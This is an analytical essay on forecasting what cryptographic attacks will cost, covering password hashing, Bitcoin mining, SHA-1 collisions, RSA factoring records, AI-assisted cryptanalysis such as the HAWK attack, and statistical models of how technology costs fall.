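Hive Systems measured 111,490 guesses a second against bcrypt at cost 10 in 2025, using twelve Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards, and 138,675 in 2026, using sixteen. The rate per card fell 7%, from about 9,300 to 8,700, so the 2026 result doesn't suggest that guesses got cheaper. Hive Systems presents it as a third straight year of faster guessing, and its time for trying every random eight-character password fell from 225 years in 2024 to 164 in 2025 and 132 in 2026.

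Expensive AI chips don't help with password guessing either. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports a comparison by the security firm Specops in which the RTX 5090 beat two data-centre chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X. Hive Systems explains that hashing uses simple integer arithmetic, while AI chips are built for the floating-point arithmetic used to train models. A forecast of password-guessing costs based on the price of AI computing would therefore have been wrong, even though both run on chips called GPUs.

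### Why the average says little about the typical victim

Every random 56-bit key costs the same to find on average, so one price describes every victim. Passwords differ because people pick likely ones, and a guesser tries those first. Provos and Mazières built this into their definition of a secure hash. Let R be the share of users who have the most popular password, and N the number of guesses the attacker can afford. The best a hash can do is hold the attacker's chance of success to roughly

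N × R.

For a random DES key, the chance R that one guess succeeds is 1 in 7.2 × 10^16, and N × R is the share of keys tried after N guesses. If one user in a hundred chooses the same password, guessing that password succeeds on 1% of accounts. A slower hash makes each guess take longer, but the delay on a single guess is too short to notice.

Kaspersky, a security company, studied 231 million leaked passwords. According to Gadget Review's *Gaming GPUs Can Crack Your Passwords In Minutes*, one RTX 5090 graphics card could crack 48% of them within a minute and 60% within an hour if a site had protected them with MD5, an old and fast hash. The card tests 219.5 billion MD5 guesses a second. Guessing for sixty times as long cracks only another 12% of the passwords, and the same diminishing return can be inferred from Morris and Thompson's figures.

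The same card is about 25 million times slower against bcrypt at cost 10. The defender's choice of hash therefore adds nearly 25 bits of work, or 37 years of Moore's law at 18 months per bit. This protects users with unusual passwords very well but barely helps those with the most predictable ones. Hive Systems found an obvious password behind bcrypt in about three seconds.

Random-looking passwords can be predictable too. Morris and Thompson described an installation that issued its users eight-character passwords of letters and digits. Trying every possible password of this kind would have taken 112 years on a PDP-11/70. But the program that generated them had only about 33,000 possible starting values, so a friendly user was able to find every password in about a minute of machine time.

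### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose records are kept by competing computers. A miner takes a block of recent transactions, adds an arbitrary number and hashes the result. If the hash is below a target, the miner publishes the block and collects new coins, currently 3.125 bitcoins. Otherwise the miner changes the number and tries again. Nobody has published a useful shortcut for the hash function, SHA-256, so miners have to search by trial and error.

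The target determines how many attempts it takes to find a block, on average about D × 2^32 at difficulty D. The software adjusts D after every 2,016 blocks to keep blocks about 600 seconds apart, so the network makes about D × 2^32 / 600 attempts a second. Bitcoin's public ledger records D for its whole history, so this large search is unusually well documented.

| Date | Difficulty | Attempts per second | Attempts in a year at that rate |
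|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 1 | 7 million | 2^47.7 |
| End of 2010 | 14,500 | 100 billion | 2^61.5 |
| End of 2012 | 3 million | 21 trillion | 2^69.2 |
| End of 2013 | 1.2 billion | 8.5 × 10^15 | 2^77.8 |
| Start of 2016 | 104 billion | 7.4 × 10^17 | 2^84.3 |
| October 2025 (peak) | 156 trillion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2^94.8 |
| June 2026 | 125 trillion | 8.9 × 10^20 | 2^94.5 |
| 27 November 2026 | 145 trillion | 1.04 × 10^21 | 2^94.7 |

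The last row uses the difficulty in BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). The hash rate has risen 145-trillion-fold in under 18 years, while Moore's law alone would give a rise of about 4,000-fold. The rest comes partly from more machines, as in the DES contests, and partly from hardware better suited to mining.

Bitcoin miners began with ordinary processors, moved to graphics cards in 2010 and tried programmable chips in 2011. The first custom chips arrived in early 2013, and the network's hash rate rose about 400-fold that year. DES key search had used the same kinds of hardware, but it earned no income to pay for the next upgrade.

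Energy per attempt is a better measure of technical progress because it doesn't depend on how many machines are running. An ordinary processor in 2009 used roughly 10 million joules per trillion attempts, and a good graphics card used about 500,000. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, rated its 2013 Antminer S1 at 2,000 joules per trillion attempts, its 2016 S9 at 98, its 2023 S21 at 17.5, and its water-cooled S23, announced in 2025, at 9.5.

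Between the S1 and the S9, energy per attempt halved about every seven months. Since then it has halved roughly every two and a half to three years. The early chips used old manufacturing processes, and designers could catch up with the best available processes in a few years. After that they had to wait for the processes themselves to improve.

### Ninety bits

The 1996 report by Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret until about 2016. As a rough check, the Bitcoin network made about 5 × 10^25 attempts, or 2^85, during 2016, so a full 90-bit search at that speed would have taken about 25 years.

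At the 2026 rate of 10^21 attempts a second, the network makes about 3.16 × 10^28 attempts a year, since a year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. That is a little under 2^95 (3.96 × 10^28), and equivalent to about 25 full searches of a 90-bit key space every year. One full search would take two weeks, and finding a key would take one week on average. In mid-2018 the network first became fast enough to complete a 90-bit search within a year, so the advice held until its date, with about two years to spare against the largest search on Earth.

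A mining attempt runs SHA-256 twice, which is different work from testing a key. Blaze and colleagues allowed up to eight bits for differences between ciphers, so the comparison is accurate only to within a few bits.

Mining income also gives an estimate of what the search would cost. BTC Mining Markets reports that a machine making 10^15 attempts a second earns 0.00043328 bitcoins a day, about $26 at the price of $59,864 when its review period closed. The 2^89 attempts that an average 90-bit search needs would earn about $190 million. In 1996 Blaze and colleagues estimated that recovering a 75-bit key would cost an intelligence agency $19 million. Adding 15 bits and then applying their rule that the cost halves every 18 months, for 31 years, gives about $370,000 for a 2026 search, which is roughly 500 times too low.

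Some of that gap arises because each attempt involves different work, and because mining income has to cover electricity and profit, which the 1996 figure omitted. If the starting price was right, the cost halved about every 2.6 years. If it was 14 times too low, as EFF's materials suggest, the cost halved about every 2 years. Both are close to the halving time of 2.2 to 2.9 years between EFF's machine and COPACOBANA.

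Electricity added little to the cost of a COPACOBANA search, but it is a major cost at this scale. At the S21's rated efficiency, an average 90-bit search would use about 3 billion kilowatt-hours, so a modern forecast in dollar-hours alone would leave out much of the cost.

An attacker could not use the Bitcoin network to find a 90-bit key, because its chips compute SHA-256 only in the arrangement that mining requires and cannot test a key for any cipher. The attacker would have to design a different chip and order it on a similar scale, without mining income to pay for it. Mining is therefore better evidence of how far search costs can fall when the search earns money than of what any attacker could do today.

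The network also shrinks when mining pays less. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that difficulty fell about 20% between October 2025 and mid-June 2026 and was still below its peak in early November. Difficulty fell even though mining machines did not get worse. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that miners sold bitcoin at record rates and redirected power to AI data centres, and that the mining company Hut 8 had signed AI contracts worth $26.6 billion. Miners could reuse their electricity supply for AI, but not their mining chips.

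## Forecasts overtaken by better methods

Searches for DES keys and Bitcoin blocks use the same method from year to year, so their cost depends only on hardware and engineering. For hash functions and public-key systems, researchers have also kept finding methods that need fewer steps. The hash function SHA-1 is a good test of how much these new methods affect forecasts, because in 2012 an engineer forecast the cost of a collision for several later years.

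### Walker's forecast for SHA-1

SHA-1 produces a 160-bit fingerprint, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^80 attempts. Schneier, in *Ever Better Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, recounts that in 2005 cryptographers found a method needing 2^69, which they later reduced to 2^63. The 2005 result cut the work by a factor of 2^11 at once, a gain that would take about sixteen years under Moore's law.

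A second jump turned out to be false. In 2009 a team announced an attack needing only 2^52 steps, and Schneier wrote that if the analysis was correct, a real collision should follow within the year. The team later withdrew its estimate. The first collision came almost eight years after the announcement and took about 2,200 times as many steps as the team had estimated.

Jesse Walker of Intel posted his forecast to a NIST mailing list, and Schneier reprinted it in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* in October 2012. Walker assumed that an attack by Marc Stevens of CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, would need 2^60 SHA-1 computations. At 2^14 processor cycles each, that came to 2^74 cycles. A server with four eight-core processors supplied 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack would take 2^13, or about 8,000, server-years. Amazon rented servers for about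 four cents an hour, or $350 a year, so the attack would cost $2.77 million.

Walker then assumed that the rental price would stay fixed and that a server's power would double every 18 months. The projected cost fell to $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. He concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project could by 2021. He left out graphics cards, custom chips and better cryptanalysis, so he warned that the need to replace SHA-1 was probably more urgent than his figures suggested.

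Readers of Schneier's blog found two likely errors within hours. Ilya Albrekht pointed out that a recent Intel processor needed only 4.6 cycles per byte, or about 300 for a 64-byte block, while Walker had allowed 16,384 cycles per block, which made his price about 55 times too high. Kevin Bowling objected that the server Amazon rented for four cents was about a tenth as powerful as the one Walker had described, which made the price about ten times too low. If both were right, Walker's starting price was roughly five times too high. Stevens also thought a more refined analysis might give a significantly lower cost, according to CWI's *Security guru Schneier* (2012).

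### What SHA-1 collisions cost

In October 2015 Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin found a collision in SHA-1's inner function, which is easier to find than a collision in the whole hash. The search took ten days on 64 graphics cards. From this they estimated that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000, between a sixth and a ninth of Walker's figure for that year. In their abstract, which Schneier reprinted in *SHA-1 Freestart Collision*, they attribute the lower cost to graphics cards, which were better value than ordinary processors. They also urged the industry to reject a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites through 2016.

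The first full collision followed in February 2017. *First Collision for Full SHA 1*, by Stevens and colleagues at CWI and Google, put the work at 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, which took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-card time. Renting graphics cards for the larger of the attack's two stages would have cost about $560,000 at Amazon's normal rate, or $110,000 for a buyer willing to wait for spare capacity. Walker's trend gives $275,000 for 2017, between the two. Schneier (2017), in *SHA-1 Collision Found*, called the 2012 estimate "pretty accurate".

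By January 2020 the cost was well below the trend. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin put it at $11,000 for an ordinary collision and $45,000 for a chosen-prefix collision, according to Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020). In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker decides in advance how each of the two documents begins, which is harder but more useful for forgery. Leurent and Peyrin produced one for about $75,000, more than their estimate because graphics cards cost more to rent at the time and they wasted some of the computing.

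| Year | Walker's trend | Later estimate for an ordinary collision | Trend divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000–120,000 | 6 to 9 |
| 2017 | $275,000 | $110,000–560,000 (larger stage only) | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 | 6 |

### Graphics cards or better methods

Leurent and Peyrin also published step counts, which help separate the two causes. Their improvements cut an ordinary collision from 2^64.7 SHA-1 computations to 2^61.2 on the same model of graphics card, an elevenfold reduction. Without that reduction, the $11,000 collision would have cost about $125,000, nearly twice the 2020 figure from Walker's trend.

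Each computation was also about 14 times cheaper than Walker's trend implied. Part of the gap came from his starting price, which was probably about five times too high. That leaves a factor of about three for graphics cards, but Bowling's correction was only a rough order of magnitude, so the true factor could easily be twice or half that.

The forecast was close to the outcome because Walker had also assumed a much shorter attack than anyone carried out. The 2017 method, measured on a graphics card, needed 26 times as many steps as the 2^60 he had assumed.

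| Cause | Effect on the 2020 cost, compared with Walker's trend |
|---|---|
| The 2017 attack needed more steps than he assumed | 26 times higher |
| Each step was cheaper than he assumed | 14 times lower |
| Leurent and Peyrin needed fewer steps | 11 times lower |
| All three together | 6 times lower |

Schneier was right that the total was close, but each of the three errors was larger than the net error, and a forecaster could not have counted on them to cancel out.

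### Factoring, from RSA-129 to 2010

An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor it into those primes can read messages encrypted with the key. In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and offered $100 to whoever could read it. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors, after about 600 volunteers had lent them computers for eight months.

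Rivest's forecast that factoring RSA-129 would take 40 quadrillion years was wrong from the start, though it is often cited as a forecast defeated by mathematical progress. In 1978 Rivest and his co-inventors, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, published a formula for the number of operations that factoring would take. For 129 digits it gives about 7 × 10^17 operations, or 22,000 years at the million operations a second they assumed. Rivest's forecast was nearly two trillion times that. The 1994 factorization used about 1.6 × 10^17 computer instructions, so the formula was correct to within about a factor of five. Better methods still mattered, because nobody in 1977 had a practical program that could factor as efficiently as the formula assumed.

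Atkins and his colleagues concluded that an organisation with a few million dollars and a few months could factor the 512-bit numbers then in common use. Researchers factored one in August 1999.

In 2000 the mathematician Richard Brent fitted a line to past records and found that the cube root of the number of digits rose steadily with time. His formula for the year in which somebody would factor a number of D digits was

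13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6.

Brent's formula predicted the date of one record almost to the month, but its later predictions were many years too early. Two of the names in the table include a digit count and two include a bit count.

| Number | Bits | Digits | Brent's year | Year factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | 232 | 2010 | December 2009 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 250 | 2012 | February 2020 |
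| RSA-260 | 862 | 260 | 2013 | September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 270 | 2014 | September 2026 |
| Any 1,024-bit RSA number | 1,024 | 309 | 2018 | None publicly by December 2026 |

Other forecasters made the same mistake. In 2007 a team took 11 months to factor a 307-digit number whose special form made it easier to factor than an RSA number of the same length. Researchers then named 1,024-bit RSA as the next hurdle, according to Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007). The team behind the RSA-768 record wrote in 2010 that it was reasonable to expect an academic project to factor a 1,024-bit number well within the decade.

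These forecasts assumed that the pace of the 1990s would continue. Lenstra and Verheul allowed for better methods by assuming that the effort needed to factor a given number would halve every 18 months even on unchanged hardware. Combined with Moore's law, this meant the cost would halve every nine months. But the best method is still the number field sieve, which dates from around 1990, and researchers have only refined it since. Factoring records, like the DES contests, also depend on how much computing somebody is willing to gather, and RSA Laboratories stopped offering prizes in 2007.

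### The records of 2026

After more than six years without a new RSA factoring record, two came within 16 days. Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Cook estimated in *New RSA number factored* that an RSA key of that size is about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 on 19 September using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

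Neither record needed new mathematics. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics cards. The computation took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-card time. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, ran it on idle cards. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring website, classifies the 2026 results as faster engineering.

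Setting a record takes much more machine time on ordinary processors. RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years in 2020. The usual formula for the number field sieve implies that RSA-896 is about seven times as hard and would take about 18,000 core-years. One graphics card therefore did the work of roughly 600 cores, though the formula is only approximate at these sizes.

This resembles the gain Wiener made in 1993 by designing a better DES chip from mature technology. Suitable graphics cards had been on sale for years before anyone used them to set a factoring record. Adapting the software had required scarce specialists, and AI shortened that work. A forecaster looking only at chip prices would have missed both the delay and its sudden end.

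Accounts of AI's part in the earlier RSA-260 record differ. Scientific American presented the record as going against the recent trend of AI results, while kjfriedo's Slovak-language report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited graphics cards and AI agents.

The records provide little evidence about the 2,048-bit RSA keys that most systems now use. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number with the same method would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

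### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 an AI model found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, instead of only speeding up a known attack. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to survive attacks by future quantum computers. It had been through two years of expert review, and nobody had deployed it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic.

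Halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the attacker's work by a factor of 2^64. At one bit every 18 months, Moore's law would take 96 years to give the attacker an equivalent gain.

Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers keys. The model's other result, a faster attack on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds than the real one, was harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps verify it only if experts agree that the theorem states the right thing. Neither attack affected any system in use.

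The $100,000 is one of the few published costs of discovering a shortcut, and it is less than half of what EFF spent on its DES machine. But it is the cost of one success. A forecast would also require knowing how many schemes the models attacked without success and what those attempts cost. More computing allows more attempts, but it does not determine how many schemes have a weakness to find.

### The December 2026 disclosures

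On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

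Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and gave no costs or running times. They are moving their own systems to NIST's standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

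Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat" (The Record, December 2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA, according to Bloomingbit (December 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outside experts' guesses about which algorithms are affected. Several point to elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used public-key method, but no official source has confirmed these guesses.

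Some coverage confused these findings with work Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) described that work as theoretical and no threat to current systems. The companies say the lattice work is unrelated to the weaknesses they are withholding.

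#### Official timetables

The disclosures have already disrupted one official forecast. NIST had planned to discourage RSA and similar public-key methods from 2030 and to disallow them from 2035, according to *Is RSA broken?*. On 3 December NIST (2026) called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate its projections in light of what AI can now do. Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable.

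Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed". Any published cost estimate for attacking the affected algorithms was therefore too high from the start, even if it was accurate for the best method known at the time. Forecasters could not have found this error by tracking the price of computing.

Moving to newer algorithms also carries risk. Schneier (2026) wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the NSA's advice surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. HAWK was from the same generation of algorithms.

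Future jumps may also be less visible. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limit commercial use of AI in the field. Governments already keep secret any search machines they have built. If new methods also become secret, public estimates of attack costs will be a less reliable guide to what the best-equipped attackers can do.

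### Allowing for jumps in a forecast

In his 2015 post, Schneier gave three reasons why attacks improve: computers get faster, which is generally predictable; people refine existing attacks, which is somewhat predictable; and cryptographers invent new attacks, which is not predictable at all. The move to graphics cards was a refinement. It was easy to predict that it would make factoring cheaper, but much harder to predict when.

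A forecaster can start by estimating the number of steps and the price of each step separately. Walker did this, which is why we can see where he went wrong. He could also have given a range for the number of steps. Published estimates for SHA-1 ran from 2^52 to 2^63 within a few years, a spread of about 2,000-fold.

Attack methods have not improved at a steady rate. Lenstra and Verheul's rate was too fast to match the factoring records of the 2010s, but it would have been far too slow to predict the 2005 attack on SHA-1. The attack on HAWK was equivalent to 96 years of progress at that rate.

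Forecasts are more realistic when they treat a new attack as an event with a probability. Daniel Bernstein found that by 2023 researchers had broken nearly half of the 69 post-quantum schemes that NIST accepted for review in 2017. He counted a scheme as broken if at least its smallest version offered less protection than it should have. That is a useful starting rate for new schemes, but too high for one that has survived decades of study. Even a small annual risk adds up. At an illustrative 3% a year, the chance of at least one serious break over twenty years is 46%.

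AI may raise these rates, but HAWK and the December findings cannot show by how much, because all of these successes come from companies that chose which models to test, which schemes to attack and what to publish. A forecaster could reasonably use a higher rate than the historical one and revise it as laboratories report failures as well as successes.

How much a new method improves an attack matters as much as how likely the method is to appear. Doubling the key length, a precaution Blaze and colleagues mentioned in 1996, would have covered an attack that halves the strength, as the one on HAWK did. Longer keys help much less against a method like the number field sieve, whose cost grows far more slowly with key length.

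Designers also need to be able to replace an algorithm quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argued that the episode had made this ability, rather than faith in any one algorithm, the real measure of readiness. DES stayed in use for years after cheap machines could break it, so forecasts should also include the time needed for replacement.

For SHA-1, such a forecast might have estimated that a collision using Stevens's method would cost $173,000 in 2018, and stated the odds that the real number of steps would be ten times higher or lower. It would also have given the year by which browsers and certificate issuers could stop relying on SHA-1.

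## Statistical studies of falling technology costs

To put odds on the cost of a future attack, a forecaster needs odds on the price of each step and on the number of steps. The price is easier to forecast. Chips, chemicals and solar panels all have long price records, and researchers have used them to measure how far off simple extrapolations tend to be.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

In these studies, Moore's law means that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year, with a different percentage for each technology. The main alternative is Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so increasing production lowers cost sooner.

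In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data available up to each past year, forecasting later costs, and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology's costs are than from choosing the right law.

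Wright's law and Moore's law forecast costs about equally well because production usually grows at a steady rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that cumulative production of transistors doubled about every 1.2 years, and that each doubling cut the cost by about 45%. Together, these rates mean that the cost halved about every 1.4 years, which is a form of Moore's law.

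Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law had only a slight advantage over Moore's law across 51 technologies, even though their tests used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. For this reason, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) uses Moore's law for its main forecasts, though it acknowledges that Wright's law has become standard in the field.

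The choice matters more when someone might suddenly order many machines. Bitcoin mining fits Wright's law well because efficiency improved fastest while miners were buying custom chips in huge numbers. But better chips also gave miners a reason to buy more, and Lafond and colleagues did not try to separate the two effects.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gave Moore's law an error band. Their model works with the natural logarithm of cost, y:

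y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises the price one year, the next year's fall starts from the higher price.

To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The expected squared error is

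K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term, τ, comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and this error grows the further the trend is extrapolated. With five years of data and a twenty-year horizon, the terms are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from misjudging the trend.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of cost data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year. For long horizons, Lafond and colleagues approximate this effect by multiplying the formula's squared error by about 1.9.

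The corrected formula matched the errors well at nearly every horizon, but Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% to fit those same errors, which weakens the match as evidence. They also left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The band therefore applies to technologies already known to be improving, as computing is. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast.

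### The 1996 forecast with an error band

The formula can be used to check Blaze and colleagues' forecast for 2006, which was about 5.5 days per DES key, compared with COPACOBANA's 8.7 days. They gave no error band, so K has to be estimated from similar technologies. Transistors and memory chips are reasonable choices because the 18-month halving they assumed lies between the rates at which those two became cheaper.

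Farmer and Lafond put K at 0.24 for transistors, from 38 years of data, which gives 37 yearly changes. The expected squared error ten years ahead is

0.24² × 1.9 × (10 + 10²/37) ≈ 1.39.

The square root, 1.18, is the standard deviation. Because the model uses logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of e^1.18, or about 3.3, in either direction. About 95% of outcomes should fall within two standard deviations, a factor of about 11 in either direction.

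| Shocks like those of | K | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations | Band around 5.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.24 | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 12 hours to 58 days |
| Memory chips | 0.38 | 6.5-fold | 42-fold | 3 hours to 230 days |

The outcome was 1.6 times the forecast, well inside both bands. On the transistor figures, a miss that small should happen only about three times in ten. A forecaster in 1996 would have had fewer years of data, but even with 20 yearly changes the 11-fold factor rises only to 13.

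The band assumes that the forecaster knows today's price, but Goldberg and Wagner's measurements put the 1996 price at about three times the report's figure. That threefold gap is nearly as large as one standard deviation of the ten-year forecast error calculated from the transistor figures.

Even a band this wide can rule out some outcomes. Diffie and Hellman's trend, extended 21 years from 1977 to 1998, missed the EFF machine by a factor of more than 2,000. The same calculation allows for an error of a factor of about 45 using the transistor data and 420 using the memory-chip data, so ordinary price shocks are unlikely to explain the miss. With only ten yearly changes to work from, however, the memory-chip factor would grow to about 4,700, enough to include the miss, and the forecast would rule out very little.

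### A century and a half of computing costs

The model assumes that the average rate of improvement stays the same, but that rate changes greatly over the longest record of computing costs. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between hand calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006. Nearly all of the fall came after a break in the trend around 1944.

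The table converts his growth rates, which compare the typical machine of one period with that of the next. The last column shows what each rate would amount to over ten years.

| Change between periods | Halving time | Fall in cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 13 years | 1.7-fold |
| 1940s to 1950s | 1.8 years | 49-fold |
| 1950s to 1960s | 1.6 years | 71-fold |
| 1960s to 1970s | 2.2 years | 22-fold |
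| 1970s to 1980s | 2.4 years | 18-fold |
| 1980s to 1990s | 11 months | 1,700-fold |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 14 months | 430-fold |

The 18-month rule implies a hundredfold fall every ten years, and only the row for the 1950s to 1960s comes very close. Diffie and Hellman assumed the hundredfold rate at the start of the slowest period of postwar progress.

Some of the variation may come from how performance is measured. Nordhaus had to change his performance measure as computers changed, from addition times to modern benchmark programs. Nordhaus (2002) also noted in *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of the study, that speeds on ordinary consumer software had risen significantly more slowly since 1992 than speeds on scientific benchmarks. The price of computing therefore depends on the task. Between EFF's machine and COPACOBANA, the cost of a DES search halved only every 2.2 to 2.9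 years, while Nordhaus's general figure was halving in little over a year.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 and found that costs were still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. They had chosen 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years when the trend could change, so the date of the slowdown is approximate. They also distinguished how quickly a processor finishes one task from its throughput, the number of tasks it completes in a given time. Gains on single tasks slowed after about 2005, when designers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chips. Throughput kept improving at about its old rate for another decade because chips gained more cores. Exhaustive search divides perfectly among cores, so only the later slowdown would have affected it much.

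### AI chips since 2023

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated the price of AI computing from the sales and prices of 24 chips. The average dollar spent on them bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, so performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

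Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over ten years, the total gain would be about 22-fold at the low end of the confidence interval and 160-fold at the high end, and that range leaves out future shocks. Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that uncertainty about the trend adds more than three times as much squared error as the shocks do, given three years of data and a ten-year horizon.

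Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016. This longer comparison also gives a doubling every 1.7 years, which lends some support to the earlier estimate.

The buyer can affect the price of computing as much as the date does. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a gap equal to more than two years of improvement at the trend rate. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's profit. An attacker who rents computing pays a profit margin on either chip.

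These figures are based on peak speeds from specification sheets, and other measures give different results. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts calculations on 32-bit numbers, but AI training now mostly uses shorter numbers, which chips process faster. It also leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling.

### Operations and budgets

All these methods forecast the price of an operation that people already know how to perform. They don't estimate how many operations an attack will need, and for SHA-1 that number fell by a factor of eleven between 2017 and 2020.

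AI prices have also fallen much faster than better chips alone would explain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell about five- to tenfold a year. At Epoch AI's rate of chip improvement, chips alone would account for a factor of 1.5 a year. The rest comes from better algorithms and from economic forces such as competition between suppliers.

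Fitting the error model to these prices would not help much. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. If their fitted line held at a fivefold yearly fall, K would be about 1.2, and a single year's shock would typically change the price by a factor of three or more. This is only a rough guide, because no technology in their data improved that fast, but it suggests that forecasts of the cost of AI performance go out of date within a year or two.

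Price forecasts also leave out how much people will spend. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold. A 3.5-fold rise in spending and a 1.5-fold gain in performance per dollar multiply to slightly more than five, so a forecast based on chip prices alone would have missed the rise in spending, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

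Lenstra and Verheul assumed that attackers' budgets double every ten years, whereas spending on training a leading AI model has been doubling about every seven months. Developers spend that money to build products, so attackers' budgets need not grow at the same pace. But once a model exists, an attacker pays only to use it.

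## Tests of AI attack ability at different compute budgets

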